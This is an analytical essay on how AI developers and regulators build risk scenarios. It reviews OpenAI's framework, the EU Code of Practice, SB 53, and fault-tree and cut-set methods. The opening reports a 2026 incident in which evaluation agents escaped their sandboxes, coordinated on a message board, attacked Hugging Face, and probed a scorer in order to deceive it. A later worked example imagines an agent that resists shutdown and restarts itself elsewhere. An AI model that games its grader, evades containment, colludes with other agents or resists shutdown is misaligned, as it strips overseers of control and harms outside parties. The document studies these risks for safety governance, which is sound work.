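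The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Mistakes in the benchmark made many agents' tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours these agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, it didn't. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it.

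Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were involved on 20 July.

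The damage fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The break-in therefore tests whether OpenAI had identified the pathway in its framework, as a near miss between two aircraft tests the rules meant to prevent collisions.

### Which parts OpenAI had foreseen

| Part of the pathway | The 2025 framework | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Tracked, with a threshold for automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Agents found unknown flaws and broke into production systems |
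| Loss of control | Mentions models that bypass sandboxes and monitoring | Agents got out of their sandboxes and onto the internet |
| Internal use | Covers significant internal agents and large-scale internal deployment | The agents were taking an internal test |
| Many agents acting together | Defines each category by what a single model or system can do | About 1,200 agents communicated and 700 attacked |

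OpenAI had foreseen the cyber capability clearly and had described much of the loss of control. In the entry for "High" cyber capability, OpenAI warns that models able to bypass technical safeguards "such as sandboxing or monitoring services" could compromise its ability to deal with every other risk. The entry for "Critical" capability lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets.

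However, the warning about sandboxes applies to cyber skill combined with long-range autonomy. OpenAI had a threshold for cyber skill, but long-range autonomy was only a research category and had none, so OpenAI had no agreed point at which to conclude that the danger had arrived. This is a drawback of requiring tracked risks to be measurable. The abilities to act without direction and to undermine safeguards both mattered in July, and OpenAI had listed both without setting thresholds.

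The framework covers internal use less completely. It requires strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a "High" cyber model, and it allows OpenAI to assess a model during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk. But OpenAI normally tests a model first and then decides which safeguards it needs. Under the framework, testers also use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. This is the right way to measure a capability, but it can make the test itself dangerous. Anthropic's gap on its human feedback platforms was a similar oversight.

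OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, came a little closer by covering internal deployment "in some cases" where a model might circumvent oversight. By then, agents in training had already reached the internet without permission.

The largest gap in OpenAI's categories was agents acting together. The closest any category comes is a model "colluding with oversight models", which is a different problem from hundreds of agents dividing up the work of an attack. In July, some agents assigned tasks to others, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time would have underestimated what they could do together.

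### Was it an outlier?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it names are impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that led other agents astray.

Impossible tasks were fairly common, as 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The three events also weren't independent, because an agent with an impossible task keeps working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

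Scale also makes rare behaviour likely. Suppose that OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and that each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86

After that, the others only have to find it, and more than 50 agents did so within a few hours. An analyst who considered only how likely a single agent was to behave this way would have underestimated the risk.

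There had also been warnings:

- By 26 May, agents in training had used a message board and reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after that service had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and tightened access, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

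The attack on Hugging Face grew out of tests that began the next day. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, in hindsight.

Outsiders can't check this account well. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their remit did not include OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call such a report independent. The evidence that staff missed warnings comes from OpenAI and is credible because it embarrasses the company, but it may be incomplete.

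### Similar incidents elsewhere

Other organisations soon reported similar incidents, including the cases already mentioned, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. METR had documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

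These cases weaken the claim that the July incident was an outlier, though they differ in scale and cause, and no other company has reported hundreds of agents attacking together. Several happened in cyber evaluations, where developers ask a capable model to break into something and rely on the surrounding system to keep the attack inside the test. If that system has a gap, it can be hard to tell the model's success at its task from a failure of containment.

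### How OpenAI changed its approach

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, its next major model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any development because of safety concerns.

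OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the model behind the attack was not being monitored because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the runs it covers.

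In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework again before a model did so. Instead, Astra reached that level two weeks after OpenAI announced the rewrite.

Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The proposal addresses the gap revealed in July, since it would require the safety argument before training continues rather than before release.

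OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a news summary in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so alignment matters more.

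The reviews between stages would not have prevented the July attack, since the model was still in research and OpenAI had no plans to release it. The changes within the research stage would have mattered most. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access, monitors everything they produce, and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order.

A smaller incident on 20 September tested part of this. An agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. That is far better than in July, when the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. The delay suggests that the slowest step is now a human decision, and the 35-second switch can't make that decision faster.

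### What OpenAI must do about threat models

OpenAI continued to apply the 2025 framework while it worked on the new one. The 2025 framework requires a threat model for every tracked category. Each threat model must identify specific risks of severe harm and set matching capability thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves these threat models. For research categories, OpenAI promises to develop the threat models further and publish summaries where feasible.

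When a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI must also identify how the planned deployment could plausibly lead to severe harm, match each of these paths to safeguards, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. It considers malicious users and misaligned models separately. The resulting report must also include an assessment of the remaining risk, which can be in words because the framework doesn't require a probability.

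This second duty is more useful because it applies to a particular setting. If OpenAI had done the same exercise for the ExploitGym runs, somebody would have had to ask what thousands of agents could reach through a service they all shared. The move towards safety cases for training could make that exercise routine, provided the new rules also require it for evaluations.

### Too few scenarios, or safeguards that failed?

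One reading of the break-in is that OpenAI's scenarios were too narrow. Mowshowitz had complained in 2025 that the framework applied only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this reading. Its main lesson for threat models is that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by how well human attackers can coordinate. OpenAI is thereby admitting that many threat models, probably including its own, still assumed attackers had human limits.

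The other reading is that OpenAI knew about the scenario and its safeguards failed. The framework had warned about models that bypass sandboxes. An OpenAI policy paper from October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, says the agents got past their intended boundaries "despite existing controls". The controls also shared weaknesses, since one software service gave agents both a place to communicate and a route to the internet. The LessWrong note recommending the METR and Redwood report said people had predicted this kind of behaviour long ago, though not its details.

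The evidence favours the second reading for the escape itself. Better selection criteria would not have helped much, because staff had already seen agents misusing a shared service in June and let the run continue. Complete monitoring, or stopping the tests after 5 July, would probably have helped more.

But the narrow scenarios may be partly why the safeguards failed. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. A message board looks like an oddity to someone who expects one model to try to get out of one sandbox, but someone who had rehearsed a scenario with a thousand cooperating agents would have been more likely to treat it as the start of an attack. Such a scenario only helps if it reaches the person on call who reads the alert and decides whether to stop the run.

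## The European Union's Code of Practice: scenarios as a duty

OpenAI wrote its own criteria for tracking risks and could rewrite them after the break-in. Companies have less freedom to do this in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are risks specific to such models that could significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale. The duty to write scenarios comes from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), which the European Commission published in July 2025, and not from the Act itself.

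### Who has to follow it

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show this another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Every company with a systemic-risk model must therefore assess systemic risks, but only those that signed the Code must write scenarios. Samwald and colleagues note that even for signatories, following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

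The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro quotes its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta's own framework already uses threat scenarios, but because Meta didn't sign, regulators have to judge its method without an agreed template.

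The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025.

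The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but it soon moved to formal requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent the first on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk.

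### Loss of control, step by step

The Code sets out a sequence of steps that a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. Suppose a developer is about to sell an AI agent that keeps companies' computer systems running.

The developer first **identifies the risks**. It compiles its own list from five broad types, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, using incident data and any relevant information from the AI Office. It must also include four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2025 framework had stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear weapons to its research list, but as a signatory, OpenAI has to assess both.

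The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also lists possible sources of risk, including the ability to evade oversight, access to tools, and collusion between AI models. Collusion between agents was the largest gap in OpenAI's categories. Our developer must include loss of control, so at this stage it mainly has to explain to the AI Office how it searched for other risks.

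Next, the developer **writes scenarios**. The Code defines a scenario circularly, as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". It requires an "appropriate" number of them, at an appropriate level of detail. It has no checklist like Touzet and colleagues', so a developer could arguably comply with a paragraph that includes no barriers or specific harm.

In a better scenario for the agent, training might have taught it to treat any interruption of service as a failure. A customer notices the agent behaving strangely and tries to shut it down. The agent treats the shutdown as another fault to repair, restarts itself on rented computers and changes the administrators' passwords. The customer is a payment company, so shops across a country can't take cards for three days. The developer must describe the results of this work to the AI Office.

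The third step is to **model the risk**, which the Code defines as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which the risk might materialise. Samwald and colleagues avoid the common name for this, threat modelling, because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The developer must use state-of-the-art methods and build on its scenarios, but the Code doesn't prescribe fault trees or any other technique. In the example, the risk materialises only if the agent resists a shutdown, it has the passwords it needs to restart elsewhere, and the customer's monitoring misses this until it is too late.

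The developer then needs evidence about each of them. The Code requires tests that match how customers will use the model and minimise the chance of the model hiding its abilities. Some testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can't find any or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

The AI Office receives the modelling results, all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. If the agent resists shutdown in 1 per cent of runs, the chance that five random samples include such a run is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. The developer must separately hand over any run that materially affects its understanding of the risk. The AI Office can also ask for more samples if it knows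 that it needs them.

Fourth, the developer **estimates the probability and severity** of the harm. Suppose that 2,000 companies use the agent. Each year, one in 1,000 of them has an agent that resists a shutdown. One in ten of those agents has the necessary passwords, and monitoring misses one in five of the resulting escapes:

2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 0.04 incidents a year

That is one every 25 years. But the developer doesn't have to give a number. The Code also accepts a grid entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a single word such as "moderate". Readers of such a report would face the same problem as readers of Anthropic's "low" rating.

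Finally, the developer **decides whether the risk is acceptable**. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model hasn't reached. The tiers can also include risk estimates. This is stricter than OpenAI's 2025 framework, which left long-range autonomy as a research category with no threshold.

The developer must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. Suppose its limit is 0.05 incidents a year. The estimate of 0.04 is below this, but if the developer thinks the estimate could be three times too low, it should plan for 0.12. It then can't release the agent until it has reduced the risk and gone through the steps again. But the developer chooses both the limit and the margin, so a company that wanted to release the agent could set the limit at 0.2, provided it could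 justify that figure to the AI Office.

All of this goes into a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. National security law is the only ground for redactions. The report must justify the decision and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which in the example might include more than 2,000 companies using the agent. Stating these conditions is one of the Code's best requirements, because regulators learn in advance what would prove the developer wrong. The developer must update the report if such a condition occurs, or after a serious incident or near miss. For its most capable models, it must normally do so at least every six months. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

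### Models that are still in testing

The Code fits the July break-in less well. Signatories must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, but the full sequence applies mainly when they put a model on the market. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model behind most of the attack.

The AI Office is nevertheless looking into it. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily provided documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the law covers loss of control once a model is on sale but not during the tests in which agents have escaped. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg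 report that formal investigations could open as early as December.

### California's numerical definition

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it leaves the method to them and doesn't require scenarios or probability estimates. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in property damage. The incident also has to be of a listed kind, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

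A numerical definition makes it easier to tell which outcomes count. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no such figure, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether three days without card payments is serious enough to count. But California's figures describe only the size of the harm, and a developer still has to decide how likely a 50-death incident must be to require action.

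The figures are also far below the companies' own. An accident that killed 200 people could be catastrophic under SB 53 but wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Anthropic says in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and handles statutory definitions like California's in separate compliance documents.

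This keeps the policy focused on the worst outcomes, but it gives "catastrophic risk" two meanings within one company. When Anthropic rates catastrophic risk as low in a risk report, readers learn little about the chance of an incident that kills 60 people. The legal requirements can fit into one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for example, draws mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on SB 53.

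### Limits set by a regulator

Under both sets of rules, the developer decides how much risk is too much. Touzet and colleagues describe one possible alternative. Developers would build the risk models, and independent experts would audit them. Before certifying a model for deployment, regulators would compare the results with tolerances set in advance. In the example, a regulator would have set the limit of 0.05 before the developer made its estimate, so the developer couldn't raise the limit to 0.2 to get the agent approved.

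The audit would also go beyond the Code, under which outside evaluators test the model but nobody outside the company has to audit its scenarios and estimates before the AI Office sees them. Touzet and colleagues leave the tolerances to policymakers, because deciding how much risk to accept is a political question.

The proposal is based on a comparison of five industries, all of which combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. The table shows four of them.

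| Industry | Use of probability | Example of a fixed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Estimates the chance of core damage, then of a radioactive release, then the harm to the public | The reactor must survive a major coolant leak even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time |
| Civil aviation | Places each hazard on a grid of likelihood and severity | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
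| Banking | Estimates the likely size of losses | The bank must withstand a severe recession specified by regulators |
| Naval submarines | Only selectively, for example for new types of battery | Engineers must have verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight |

A fixed requirement covers only the accidents on its list, and before Three Mile Island this approach had been poor at predicting chains of small failures and human errors. But the protection it gives doesn't depend on estimating how likely an accident is. An aircraft that can climb after losing an engine is safe from that failure even if engines fail ten times as often as anyone estimated. A probability estimate can cover thousands of accident sequences, but it may be badly wrong.

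Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both methods, and that for some harms the probability must be zero. They admit that nobody can currently guarantee a zero probability. Developers don't design a model part by part from known principles, so they can't list every credible accident, and models sometimes find ways around rules. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

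Zero seems too high a standard, and the other industries don't meet it either. Meeting the take-off rule shows only that an aircraft can survive one specified failure. Regulators could already impose similar rules on the systems around a model. For example, they could require a developer to show that staff can stop every running copy of an agent within a minute, even if the main monitoring system has failed. An ordinary drill would test the shutdown switch but not an agent trying to disable it, so a team of human or AI attackers would have to play the agent.

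### Missing data and convenient scenarios

One objection to any numerical limit is that AI has almost no record of failures. Nobody has failure rates for an agent's willingness to be shut down like those engineers have for a reactor's pumps and valves. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge the lack of historical data and propose using expert judgement, updated as evidence arrives. The Code should help supply that evidence because signatories must report serious incidents. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

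But regulators can't confirm from incident reports that a rare catastrophe is rare enough. A limit of 0.05 incidents a year across all 2,000 customers means one incident every 20 years. By a standard rule of thumb, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below this takes three times as long without an incident. That is 60 years, and the developer will probably replace this agent within a year. Regulators would have to rely on evidence about the separate steps, such as how often monitoring misses an escape in tests. They could still use the limit to reject a model whose own developer estimated a risk above it, but an estimate below it would be weak evidence of safety.

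The other objection is that developers will choose scenarios that suit them. A company with excellent security might include a scenario in which an agent tries to copy itself to outside computers, which the company's defences would stop, but leave out one in which a customer depends so heavily on the agent that nobody dares to turn it off. This could happen without dishonesty, because the confirmation bias that Leveson sees in safety cases could affect a list of scenarios just as easily.

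One of the Code's exemptions makes the problem worse. A developer can skip outside evaluation and the public summary if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different scenario, so a company that imagines fewer dangers may have fewer duties. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no other reason to think it more dangerous. These other conditions limit the problem, since most frontier models would fail the benchmark test.

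An audit would help only if the auditors could add scenarios as well as check the developer's calculations. Bank regulators have a more direct remedy, since they choose the hypothetical recession that each bank has to show it could survive. The AI Office could similarly write a few loss-of-control scenarios and require every developer to model them alongside its own. Companies would probably prepare best for the scenarios they knew were coming, so the AI Office would have to change some of them each year.

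## Choosing a limited set of scenarios, and what is left out

A regulator that wrote its own loss-of-control scenarios would soon have the same problem as the developers, because there are far more possible scenarios than anyone can model. Suppose an analyst distinguishes 5 kinds of attacker, 6 kinds of target and 10 methods. That already gives

5 × 6 × 10 = 300 combinations

If attackers can also get the AI model in three ways (by paying for it, stealing it or downloading it for free), the 300 scenarios become 900. SaferAI's experts spent weeks or months on a single scenario. At four weeks each, the original 300 would take 23 years.

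Many of the 300 scenarios are easy to discard, since a lone amateur is unlikely to black out several states. But even if four fifths are implausible, 60 remain, and most teams can study only a handful properly. SaferAI, for example, modelled nine.

### How the cases choose

The Frontier Model Forum thinks developers' frameworks are most useful for risks that share four features:

1. **Heightened marginal risk.** The model adds danger beyond what a similar tool, such as a search engine, already allows.
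2. **Severity and scale.** The model could seriously injure many people, or do economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
3. **Credibility.** Analysts can trace a believable route from the model to a catastrophe, even if it is unlikely.
4. **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could come too fast for anyone to respond, or be impossible to undo.

The Forum uses these features to filter risks. They resemble OpenAI's five criteria but don't require a risk to be measurable, so the Forum can include a risk that nobody knows how to test for.

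Deciding whether a scenario is credible takes the most judgement. The Forum wants developers to allow for realistic advances in AI without becoming "overly speculative", and admits that they have little evidence for distinguishing realistic advances from speculative ones. When the Forum published this advice in June 2025, a scenario in which hundreds of AI agents organise their own attack would probably have sounded speculative, but such an attack happened 13 months later.

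The severity test may also exclude AI help with conventional attacks, since a terrorist with a bomb or a gun usually kills far fewer people than an epidemic would. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give these attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, partly because a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation. Such regulation, good or bad, would be a large effect that a count of direct deaths would miss.

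Each of the seven cases uses a different rule.

| Case | How it chooses | What the rule tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Severity, credibility, speed and marginal risk | Slow harms, many small attacks, pathways that sound speculative |
| OpenAI | Five fixed criteria | Dangers that nobody can measure yet |
| Google DeepMind | Recorded attacks that AI would probably make easier | Attacks that nobody has been able to attempt |
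| SaferAI | Representative combinations of attacker, target and method | Harm without an attacker, and new kinds of attack |
| Righetti, on bioterrorism | The attackers for whom AI could make the most difference | States and well-funded teams |
| Anthropic, on misaligned models | The judgement of its own experts | Anything those experts all overlook |
| The EU's Code | Four risks named in the Code, plus any the developer finds | Inconvenient scenarios within each named risk |

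Each rule in the table is defensible, but a developer that switched from one to another would mostly just miss different scenarios. It would do better to use two rules with different weaknesses. For example, a company with time for ten scenarios could choose eight by its usual rule and two from those the rule rejected.

### Generating scenarios before choosing

A rule can only choose among scenarios that somebody has already thought of. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) complain that assessors often test a few commonly cited dangers without recording why they picked them. Their method instead starts from the AI system. The assessor lists the system's *capabilities* (what it can do), *domain knowledge* (the subjects it knows about) and *affordances* (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as sending email or running commands), then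 looks for hazards that each could create.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its orders. An assessor who lists four capabilities, three areas of knowledge and three affordances has 36 combinations to consider. One combines the ability to plan over several days, knowledge of pharmacy and permission to edit the drug database. This suggests a scenario in which managers ask the agent to reduce delays, and it removes a warning about dangerous doses because the warning slows down orders. An assessor who started from a list of criminals would miss this scenario, because it doesn't involve one.

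Wisakanto and colleagues next trace the pathway forward from the system to the harm and back from the harm to the system. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A reviewer can then see which dangers the assessor considered and dismissed. This is hard to tell from a finished list of eight or nine scenarios.

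The method covers only a sample of the possible hazards, and it depends on the assessor knowing what the system can do and where people use it. Wisakanto and colleagues call risks hidden by a blind spot in the assessment method "unknown knowns". The gap involving Anthropic's human feedback platforms seems to fit this category, since the company knew the platforms existed.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions.

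| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Someone wants the harm, or nobody does |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful |
| Entity | The risk comes from humans, from AI or from both together |
| Polarity | One agent causes the harm, or several do by interacting |
| Linearity | The steps follow one another directly, or feed back and cascade |
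| Reach | The harm stays with those involved, or spills over to others |
| Order | The harm is a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect |

Six dimensions with two values each and one with three give 192 combinations, but Chin examines six risks. AI companies usually test for three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. The others are gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, which Chin added partly because they combine the dimensions in different ways. Chin then maps a pathway from hazard to harm for each risk.

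The dimensions are most useful for checking an existing list of scenarios. An analyst classifies each scenario along every dimension and looks for values that none of them has. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios have a deliberate human attacker, so the analyst would notice that accidents are missing. OpenAI's tracked categories all concerned what a single model or system could do, so the same check would have shown that no category covered several agents.

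Analysts won't always agree on the classification. Chin describes the reach of weapons of mass destruction as "internalized", meaning the harm stays mainly with those directly involved. This seems wrong for a virus that spreads to strangers. Such disagreements matter more if the developer uses the labels to choose safeguards than if the analyst is only looking for gaps.

### Ranking scenarios with minimal cut sets

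After generating the scenarios, the analyst has to rank them. A fault tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to make the system fail, can help. The University of Nottingham's teaching slides *Fault Tree Analysis* show two trees that look different but have the same minimal cut sets. In both trees, the system fails if B and D both fail, or if A, B and C all fail. Two teams can therefore draw different trees for the same dangers, and comparing the cut sets stops an analyst from counting one danger twice.

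The hospital's fault tree had three minimal cut sets, each with one way in and the same four failures of defence. Suppose the maker of the hospital's scanners has a maintenance account that leads straight to the clinical systems. Anyone who steals the account avoids both the monitoring and any separation between networks. The invented chances of failure are 30 per cent for monitoring, 50 per cent for network separation, 40 per cent for backups and 20 per cent for finding room at nearby hospitals.

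| Way in | Chance that it works | Other failures needed | Chance of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricked employee | 50% | 4 | 0.60% |
| Scanner maker's account | 5% | 2 | 0.40% |
| Stolen password | 30% | 4 | 0.36% |
| Outdated software | 10% | 4 | 0.12% |

Attackers are six times as likely to get a stolen password as to get the scanner maker's account, but the account is more dangerous because it leaves them fewer defences to get past. An analyst with time for two scenarios should model the tricked employee and the account. Even without the percentages, the analyst could have seen that the account was a concern from the small number of events in its cut set.

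Engineers have automated this kind of ranking for decades. *Fault trees for decision making in systems analysis*, a 1975 report from Berkeley, describes a computer program that ranks failures and cut sets by importance. An AI developer also needs to know how much its model changes the probability in each row. If a model doubles the chance of evading the monitoring, from 30 to 60 per cent, the probability of the stolen password scenario rises to 0.72 per cent while that of the account scenario stays at 0.40 per cent, so the password scenario deserves more of the developer's attention.

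Cut sets also show which omissions are likely to be serious. The worst omission is a scenario that would get past every defence built for the listed scenarios. Omitting the scenario that uses the scanner maker's account might matter less. An analyst who didn't know about the account might still recommend moving the backups out of reach because of the other three scenarios, and that would block the account scenario too.

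*Can We Trust PSA?*, which compares ways of calculating risk from fault trees and event trees, found that the usual minimal cut set technique gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. One possible error is double counting. In the hospital example, the four rows add up to 1.48 per cent, but a group that tries every way in might succeed with two of them, and the sum counts that case twice. If the failures are independent, the correct figure is 1.18 per cent. The overlap hardly matters when every failure is rare, as in a reactor, but it does matter in a cyberattack, where steps often succeed half the time.

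### The category for everything else

All these methods rank only the scenarios on the list. Kaplan and Garrick's residual category makes the list complete by definition, but it needs a probability, which nobody can calculate without knowing what is in the category. Anthropic's "unlisted pathways" have the same problem.

People seem to be bad at this estimate, even for familiar machines. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment about cars that won't start, which they describe again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed students a fault tree with six main causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems", and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups got trees with three of the six causes removed, and were told that the listed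 categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First shortened tree (29) | Second shortened tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
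| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *"Other" if people had allowed for the removed causes* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

The first group gave 46.8 per cent of failures to "other" and the three removed causes together, so people who saw the first shortened tree should have put that much under "other". They put 14 per cent there and gave most of the rest to the causes they could see. Slovic and colleagues conclude that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind".

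Part of the shift may have come from people filing a missing cause under a similar one, for instance by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. But that wouldn't explain the result of a second study, in which people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures as a whole were less likely.

The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 16 mechanics who saw the first shortened tree put 21.5 per cent under "other", but the estimates of the 13 who saw the full tree implied that it should have been 44.1 per cent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as ordinary people to what the tree left out, but by their own figures the mechanics did somewhat better. They moved about 40 per cent of the missing share into "other", while the students with the same tree moved only 16 per cent.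 The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

Mistakes of this size could seriously distort a risk estimate. Suppose a developer's listed pathways account for 53 per cent of the risk, as the visible branches did in the first shortened tree, but the developer believes they account for 86 per cent. If it correctly estimates that the listed pathways cause 10 deaths a year, it will put the total at about 12, when the true total is about 19.

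Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so there is little reason to expect AI specialists to judge what a list leaves out any better than mechanics, who have seen thousands of cars that wouldn't start. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for risks that nobody can foresee. This is sensible because it at least makes the estimate err on the side of caution, but choosing the buffer's size still means guessing how much risk the listed scenarios omit.

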